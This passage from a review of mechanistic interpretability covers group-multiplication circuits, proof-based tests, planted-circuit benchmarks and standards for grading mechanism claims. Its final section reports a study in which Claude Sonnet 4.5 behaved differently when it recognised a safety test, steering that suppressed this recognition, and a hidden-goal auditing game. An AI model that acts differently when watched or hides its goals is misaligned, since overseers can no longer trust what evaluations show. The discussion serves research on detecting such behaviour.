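Wu and colleagues showed that the two groups had found different properties of the same neurons. They describe each neuron using a set of vectors that the representation's matrices rearrange among themselves. For the standard representation of S5, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. If b and b′ are two vectors from the set and v is a fixed vector, a neuron has these weights, up to scaling:

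- from x: bᵀ ρ(x) v
- from y: −vᵀ ρ(y) b′
- to answer z: −bᵀ ρ(z) b′

The weights are combinations of the entries in ρ, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found, because some rearrangements leave b or b′ unchanged. Wu and colleagues prove that a set of input weights has both properties exactly when it has this form.

The neuron that tests whether an item moves from position 5 to position 1 is an example, with v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors. If we add their outputs, the score for z is a constant minus

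Σₖ max(0, v_{u(k)} − vₖ), where u = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

If z is correct, u leaves every item in place and the sum is zero. If u swaps positions 1 and 2, the sum is 2, and if it swaps positions 1 and 5, the sum is 8. The matrix account gives both wrong answers the same trace. The accounts therefore agree on the best answer, but we can distinguish them by their scores for wrong answers.

This account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other, because their smallest suitable sets of vectors have five and ten members, respectively.

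### Using a proof to test an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 and the difference can be at most 3, the real network must be right, but if the difference could be 6, the program can't guarantee anything. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

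The program never guarantees more accuracy than the network has, even if the explanation is wrong. But to be useful, an explanation must make the proof shorter than testing all 14,400 pairs of inputs. In the idealised network, the scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so checking one pair gives the lead for all of them.

For 100 networks trained on S5, the proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to test every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their explanation. In some of those, v varied between neurons, and in others the neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. For the 55 that did fit, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%.

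A proof based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the account, because they had to choose how to make an informal explanation precise and may have made some of the bounds too pessimistic. A good guarantee, by contrast, is strong evidence that an explanation captures how the network gets its answers.

All 100 networks, including those that Wu and colleagues could not explain, had both properties that the earlier papers described. Agreement about individual neurons had therefore not established how the neurons worked together, as the failed proofs showed.

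He and colleagues have since proved part of the shared structure for all finite groups. In their simplified setting, each neuron almost surely converges to one representation, and its output weights are proportional to the product of its two sets of input weights when all three are written as matrices. Wu and colleagues had found the same relationship in trained ReLU networks. But the theorem does not require the weights to be constant on cosets, and it applies to networks that square their inputs and are trained on every pair. The combined account explains both earlier findings for ReLU networks trained on S5, but the details are known for only about half of the networks tested.

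### Checking each step and the whole explanation

Palumbo and colleagues propose axioms that an explanation of a network should satisfy. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, and another translates those terms back. The explanation must then pass four tests at every step.

| Axiom | What the researcher does | What has to match |
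| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the explanation from the beginning up to this step | The network's translated activations |
| Component equivalence | Gives this step of the explanation the network's own translated activations | The network's translated activations after the step |
| Prefix replaceability | Replaces every step of the network so far with the explanation | The network's final output |
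| Component replaceability | Replaces only this step | The network's final output |

Each match must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error rate. Testing steps together matters because their errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps fails on 5% of inputs, and no two fail on the same input, the whole explanation fails on half of all inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues found that comparing intermediate values also matters. They studied a transformer that judges whether a set of logical conditions on five true-or-false variables can all be true at once. The variables have 32 possible assignments, and the network appeared to use 34 neurons to check different groups of them. They described these neurons in two ways. The simpler description listed assignments that would activate each neuron, while the other used a decision tree that also allowed some assignments to suppress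 the neuron.

| Description of the neurons | Error rate for the neurons' states | Error rate for the final output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision tree | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simpler description reproduced the output better but described the neurons less well, so a test of outputs alone would have favoured it. The output results also depended on setting active neurons to a value higher than the threshold for counting them as active. Without this amplification, the error rates rose to 13.5% and 24.9%.

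Palumbo and colleagues then returned to the modular-addition network. They note that Nanda and colleagues had tested its steps separately but had not tested whether errors accumulated. The explanation passed all four tests without a mismatch, so they put ε at no more than 0.000335 with 95% confidence.

This result depended on what counted as a match for the second step, where the network combines the angles. Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate states as the same if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place, ε was 1. The explanation therefore predicts the intermediate state's effect on later steps, but not its exact values. The more lenient comparison can ignore irrelevant noise, but it could hide a real difference between two algorithms that give the same answer.

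*Case Studies*, an online collection of graded mechanism claims, presents this network as an example of a "fully understood" one. That seems fair for the network's choice of frequencies and its final answers, but the rounding test supports a weaker conclusion about how it combines the angles.

### Planting a circuit

Researchers can also check a method on a network whose circuit they chose. Tracr can turn a short program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) created *INTERPBENCH*, a benchmark of 86 small transformers designed to resemble ordinary trained networks more closely. Of these, 85 have circuits from Tracr programs and one has a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

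They trained each transformer to meet three requirements:

- It has to give the correct output.
- When researchers swap activations between inputs in a part assigned to the circuit, the output has to change as it does after the same swap in the original program.
- When researchers swap activations in any other part, the output must not change.

The third requirement was new. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. One part supplies 3x, as planned, but two others add x and −x. The output is correct, and swapping the planned part has the right effect. But swapping either of the other two also changes the output, so they affect the calculation despite being outside the planned circuit. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained without the third requirement often had influential parts outside the circuit.

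The networks were trained until they passed every swap in a separate test set. The planted circuits also held up when activations were replaced with averages. But when activations were replaced with zero, parts outside the circuit affected the output. Training had allowed those parts to contribute a constant signal, which swapping and averaging can't detect. So even a planted circuit is the correct answer only for certain interventions.

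In a 2024 study, Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by how well it ranked the circuit's true edges above the others. ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, and EAP-IG, which uses averaged gradients, performed best. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but with only 16 networks this doesn't show that they are equally good. Ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly.

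ACDC also clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of the network it can remove. If we picked one score at random from each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison had shown no clear difference, possibly because it relied partly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, which are less certain than the benchmark's answers.

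But some of the difference may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every swap. Small gradients would put subnetwork probing and ordinary edge attribution patching at a disadvantage, so these methods might do better on a normally trained network.

In other ways, the planted networks resemble ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues examined one example closely and found that its weights had a similar distribution to those of a network trained normally on the same task, while the Tracr weights did not. They also removed the parts that ACDC had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. In 11 tasks, the planted networks' results followed those of normally trained networks more closely than the Tracr networks' results did.

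However, each network performs only one small task, and Gupta and colleagues considered the networks too simple for a meaningful test of sparse autoencoders. The networks' training also discourages backup components, since parts outside the circuit must not affect the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on these networks will also fail on large language models. This is reasonable if the method fails because it can't find a simple circuit, but not if it fails because of the networks' unusually small gradients. Success is also limited evidence, because a method could find every edge in these networks and still miss a mechanism in a language model where several components do the same job.

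## How should a mechanism claim be graded and reported?

Most networks have no planted circuit to check an explanation against, so readers have to judge a mechanism claim from the evidence and wording in a paper. Two audits from 2026 suggest that papers often make this difficult. Other researchers have proposed standards for grading and reporting claims, but few have been properly tested.

### What papers say about their assumptions

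A test supports a mechanism claim only if certain assumptions hold. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions. For a study they reported in May 2026, a single coder examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section listing its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Three partly checked how much their conclusions depended on the assumptions, and none included a test that the coder thought could refute its claim.

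Two coders then independently classified 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. This is weaker evidence than the ten-paper audit, because the coders couldn't tell whether a paper had such a section. They saw only its title, abstract, research area, venue and year. The audit did search the main text, but Lin and Liu chose its ten papers deliberately, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

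The coders also disagreed about what counts as stating an assumption. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ was 0.26, which implies the coders would have agreed on about 42% of papers by chance. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but an unclear coding rule would also lower agreement.

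Lin and Liu also counted the papers that support a causal claim with a validation score, such as faithfulness, without stating the assumptions this requires. They found 19 of 30 when they resolved disagreements in the papers' favour and 26 when they didn't. Agreement was somewhat better on this question, with a κ of 0.43. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. They suggest that published warnings about misleading patches have made patching researchers more careful.

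They summarize the problem as "validation is not identification". For example, in the two-route network described earlier, route A alone reproduces every output, so its faithfulness is 100%. To conclude that the output depends on A, a researcher also has to assume that no other route can produce the answer, but route B can. A's score would be the same whether or not B existed, so it can't test this assumption.

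### Wording that goes further than the evidence

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice, once for what the method can show and once for what the wording implies. For example, if a paper uses a probe to claim that a model "encodes" a property, the gap is two rungs, because the probe belongs on the lowest rung and "encodes" belongs on the highest.

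Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) implied more than the method could show, 76 of them by one rung and 23 by two. A typical one-rung gap was a claim to have found "the circuit" based on a patching experiment. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't explain the overclaiming.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main annotations behind these figures, while people defined the rungs and oversaw the work. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification from identical instructions. All seven agreed on the wording's rung for only about a third of the claims, and individual models found gaps in 34% to 66% of claims. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% this time, about 12 percentage points lower than in the main annotations. Joshi and colleagues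 add that even good agreement between models would not prove their classifications correct, because the models all learned from the same literature.

Ambiguous wording is evidently common, but its measured frequency depends on the grading rules, as the word "encodes" shows. The annotators' instructions put the word on the highest rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore has a gap of two rungs under the instructions and none under the checklist. Joshi and colleagues accept that researchers often use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode something. When they stopped counting the 12 gaps that rested on conventional wording, the rate fell to 47%. They present the rate as a measure of how easily readers could misunderstand a claim, not of how many findings are wrong.

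### Grading claims by their weakest evidence

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and which strategy supports it. In the main text, authors would number the assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if it fails. For the IOI circuit, one assumption would be that the circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the behaviour, and another would be that patching opens no parallel pathway.

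Mechanistic Validity, the online framework behind the graded examples mentioned earlier, goes further and assigns a verdict. It sorts evidence into five kinds. Construct validity concerns whether the claim is precise enough to refute and specific to one task. Internal validity covers necessity, sufficiency and whether an intervention affects the target behaviour more than other behaviours. External validity concerns whether the result holds for other prompts, models and intervention strengths. Measurement validity concerns whether the scores are reliable, and interpretive validity concerns whether the description fits the evidence and rules out the alternatives.

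The evidence leads to one of five verdicts, which Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* illustrates with published work.

| Verdict | Main new requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | A precise, refutable claim and at least one measurement | Probing results without an intervention |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more than ablating random components of the same number | The IOI circuit as first published |
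| Mechanistically supported | The circuit is also sufficient, and its effect is specific | The Greater-Than circuit |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| Validated within scope | Researchers know what every component does and have confirmed a new quantitative prediction | A small transformer that learned modular addition |

Two other verdicts are not part of this order. A claim is underdetermined if the evidence fits several explanations about equally well, and disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts it. To move up the order, a claim must meet every requirement for the next verdict, so its weakest kind of evidence limits how high it can go. The grader also reports the claim's scope, its strongest and weakest evidence, and what it would need to reach the next verdict.

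The IOI circuit shows why the details of a test have to be part of the claim. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the internal evidence for the circuit as causally suggestive, strongest on necessity and sufficiency and weakest on specificity and possible confounds. The evidence for sufficiency is that the circuit accounts for 87% of the model's margin when the other components are set to their average activations. According to Mechanistic Validity, that figure falls below 50% when they are set to activations from other prompts. The post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways such ablations commonly vary and finds that the scores are highly sensitive to them.

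One drawback of a strict order of verdicts is that a claim stays at "causally suggestive" if nobody has tested sufficiency, even when weight reading and ablation agree about the component and are likely to err in very different ways. Graders may also disagree about whether an explanation is complete enough for the top verdict. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* gives that verdict to the modular-addition network, although the explanation that Palumbo and colleagues tested did not predict the exact values of an intermediate state. Two coders often disagreed about the much simpler question of whether an abstract states its assumptions, so anyone who wants to rely on the verdicts should first check that independent graders reach the same ones.

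### Fixing predictions in advance

A grader usually assesses finished work, after the authors have had a chance to fit their explanation to the results. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), Bugaud proposes a procedure that begins earlier. In the first stage, Predict, researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism and register it before generating the test data. In the second, Intervene, they change weights or activations at several strengths and with controls. In the third, Validate, they check whether the claim itself still holds under new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

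Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, small recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time. The claim concerned dimensions of the network's state that do not vary with the input. In a blind test on 300 new networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of the true cases. Edits to the weights broke the proposed mechanism in all 393 attempts. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

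The more important result may be that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet thresholds that Bugaud had registered in advance, because a standard is useful only if claims can fail it. But the procedure is designed for claims about populations of networks, and it suits small recurrent networks because researchers can train hundreds of them. Someone who studies one large language model can't test a prediction on 300 fresh copies and would have to use new prompts or components they had not yet examined, which is a weaker check.

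### Questions and audits instead of a single grade

Hu and colleagues proposed five principles in November 2026, deliberately avoiding a fixed checklist. They say researchers should treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis. Researchers should also distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, a component's effect from its role, and the roles of single components from how they work together. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across conditions, and revisit the first hypothesis if the stable pattern lies at a different level. A further principle, which applies throughout, is that every conclusion depends on the measurement methods. Hu and colleagues support the principles with past cases from neuroscience and interpretability, but they haven't tested whether using them leads to better claims.

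Lan, Oozeer and colleagues want review to continue after publication (*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, June 2026). They cite the dispute described earlier over how networks multiply permutations, which took a third paper to resolve. They propose a shared platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of particular results. The platform would record the assumptions each claim depends on and warn people following the claim if one turned out to be false. Discussion there would gradually produce guidelines for auditors.

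Nobody has built the platform yet. Lan and colleagues sketch how software could turn a circuit's minimality score into a grade from A to E, but they have not graded any published claim this way. They also describe a hypothetical audit of a model that reads patients' symptoms and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the study's results but find that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent".

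This could mislead. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.4, "not urgent" 0.2, and all other continuations 0.4. If a patch removes the other continuations, "urgent" rises to 0.67 and "not urgent" to 0.33. The probability of "urgent" has risen by two thirds, but "urgent" is still twice as likely as "not urgent", so the patch has not affected the choice between them. In the example, the auditors reject the central claim and ask for a new study.

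| Standard | What it requires | Use so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and Liu | Numbered assumptions, each with a test or a possible refutation | Sketched for the IOI circuit |
| Mechanistic Validity | Five kinds of evidence, leading to a verdict | Applied to published claims by the framework itself |
| Bugaud | Registered predictions, controlled interventions and tests in new conditions | Tried on small recurrent networks |
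| Hu and colleagues | Five questions, revisited as evidence arrives | Proposal, illustrated with past cases |
| Lan and colleagues | Shared records, open criticism and community guidelines | Proposal, with an automated check of one toy explanation |

### A worked report

The standards overlap enough that a short report on a single claim can combine them. Suppose researchers claim that a language model uses an attention head, L14H3, to turn a country's name into the name of its capital. The figures in this example are invented.

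| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs | 200 English prompts, with five templates for each of 40 countries |
| Component | The head's whole output at the last token |
| Capacity | In the product E · W_V · W_O · U, the right capital is among the ten top-scoring tokens for 28 of the 40 countries, compared with at most 3 for any other head in the layer |
| Use | Replacing the head's output with its average lowers the right capital's margin over another capital from 4.0 to 1.5 |
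| Controls | Doing the same to any other head in the layer lowers the margin by at most 0.3, and ablating L14H3 changes accuracy on unrelated tasks by less than one point |
| Surviving rival | Earlier layers work out the capital, and L14H3 only copies it |
| Shared assumptions | A single head is the right unit to study, and these countries and templates are representative |
| Prediction | Ablation will lower the margin less than half as much for the 12 countries missing from the weight result as for the other 28 |

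Neither the weight product nor the whole-head ablation depends on the basis inside the head. The researchers used the average as the replacement, so the fall of 2.5 reflects information about the particular country. The remaining margin of 1.5 suggests that other components also contribute, or that backups took over when the researchers ablated the head.

A serious rival explanation is that earlier layers have already added "Paris" to the vector for "France" by layer 14, and L14H3 only moves this information to the last token. Replacing France's activation with Italy's at the head's input wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because Italy's activation might already contain "Rome".

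The prediction can separate the two explanations. If L14H3 itself turns the country into the capital, it should help less with the 12 countries that its weights don't link to their capitals. If it copies an answer from earlier layers, there is no reason to expect this difference. The researchers should compare countries for which the model is about equally confident, since the effect might be smaller for obscure countries under either explanation. They should also register the threshold before they run the ablation on each group.

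If the prediction succeeds, researchers could write, "On these prompts, the model's answers depend partly on L14H3, which turns the country it attends to into its capital." If it fails, they should drop the last part and say only that the head helps bring the capital to the last token. They should also change the wording if evidence is missing.

| What is missing | What the researchers can still say |
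| --- | --- |
| All but one template | The claim holds for prompts of the form "The capital of X is" |
| The weight product | The answers depend on L14H3, which has an unknown role |
| Evidence that survives a change of basis, because they examined only one large coordinate | One coordinate is large in this version of the weights |
| The ablation | L14H3's weights could turn many countries into their capitals |
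| The controls | Ablating L14H3 lowers the margin, perhaps through general damage |
| A test against the rival | L14H3 either works out the capital or copies it |
| A prediction fixed in advance | The results so far fit the proposed mechanism |

Under Mechanistic Validity, even the full report would count only as "causally suggestive", because the researchers haven't shown that the head is sufficient. A single head is very unlikely to be sufficient, since other components have to recognise the question and direct the head to the country. To reach the next verdict, the researchers would have to find those components and change the claim to one about a circuit.

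### Do checklists reward form?

One objection to reporting standards is that authors will learn to write what the standards require without running good tests. Lan and colleagues gave a language model a written explanation of the IOI circuit and asked whether it contained evidence for each of ten guidelines. The explanation passed eight and failed the two on repeating the analysis with different random seeds and checking for ties when removing components. Because the language model judged only the text, a convincing description of a badly run test could pass.

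Lan and colleagues say that passing an audit doesn't prove a claim and that guidelines should not become doctrine. Lin and Liu expect some authors to write boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to distinguish it from assumptions that could fail. This leaves much of the checking to reviewers. Shared code and preregistered predictions are harder to fake than a list of assumptions, because someone else can rerun the code or see that a prediction failed.

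Numerical thresholds have their own problems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, propose scoring methods on five dimensions: how accurate their attributions are, how much of the behaviour they explain, how stable the findings are, whether the components are causally responsible, and whether people can use the explanation. One of the scores is

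specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects on the target and all control behaviours|

Suppose an ablation has an effect of 2 on the target and 0.1 on each control. Its specificity is 2/3 with ten controls but 1/3 with 40. A researcher could improve the score by testing fewer controls, so a threshold means little unless everyone uses the same set. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may be arbitrary and that other formulas could work equally well.

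Researchers can also disagree about which measure to use. The auditors in the heart-attack example prefer the difference between two logits to a probability, but in the dispute over illusory patches, one side distrusted logit differences because they can change a lot without changing the model's answer. A guideline that required only one of these measures would settle a scientific disagreement by rule. Reporting both avoids this and takes little extra work.

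### The cost of full validation

Barez and colleagues warn that evaluating all five of their dimensions could be too expensive for large studies, especially those that need human participants. Mechanistic Validity's top verdict is even harder to reach because researchers must explain every component. For a language-model circuit with dozens of heads, that could take far longer than finding the circuit.

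This is a good argument against requiring full validation for publication, but not against saying how far the evidence goes. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* makes a partial verdict the default and treats "causally suggestive" as a real result. Most circuit studies of one model and one task would reach that verdict or the next one. Several items in the worked report, such as the inputs and the surviving rival explanation, take almost no effort to state.

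Some researchers also think the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that early guidelines could be revised, and that broad methods such as patching are likely to last even as particular techniques change. Lin and Liu argue that their protocol doesn't impose a theory of causation, because authors who follow it only state assumptions their experiments already rely on.

### When prediction or control is enough

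Supporters of pragmatic interpretability question whether researchers should aim for a full account of a mechanism. Neel Nanda and colleagues set out this position in 2025. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for an important long-term problem and use whatever method works. An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful for such tasks.

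Their main example is a 2025 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it recognised signs of a safety test. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this recognition when added to the model's activations. They could then evaluate the model with less interference from the recognition, without knowing exactly how it worked. In another study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and separate teams tried to discover it with different techniques. A team succeeded if it found the goal, even if it couldn't explain the model's computation.

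Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass that task but fail in the real setting. They point to edits of a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. In the steering example, the vector might prevent the model from recognising a test, or only from saying that it recognises one. Counting such mentions could give the same result in either case, but only the first effect would make the safety test more informative.

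Supporters of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability go further, arguing that researchers should aim to reverse-engineer models completely because partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. Leo Gao, who made this case in 2025, accepts that current tools fall far short of that goal. If complete understanding were the minimum standard, no current claim about a large model would meet it, even though many such claims help people test or control these models.

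The pragmatic objection is therefore right about uniqueness, as long as the claim is only about control. "Adding this vector reduced mentions of testing on these prompts" can be well supported without any account of the mechanism, although it still needs controls and a record of side effects. "The model no longer recognises tests" is a claim about what happens inside the model, so researchers who make it have to rule out that the model still recognises tests but doesn't mention them.
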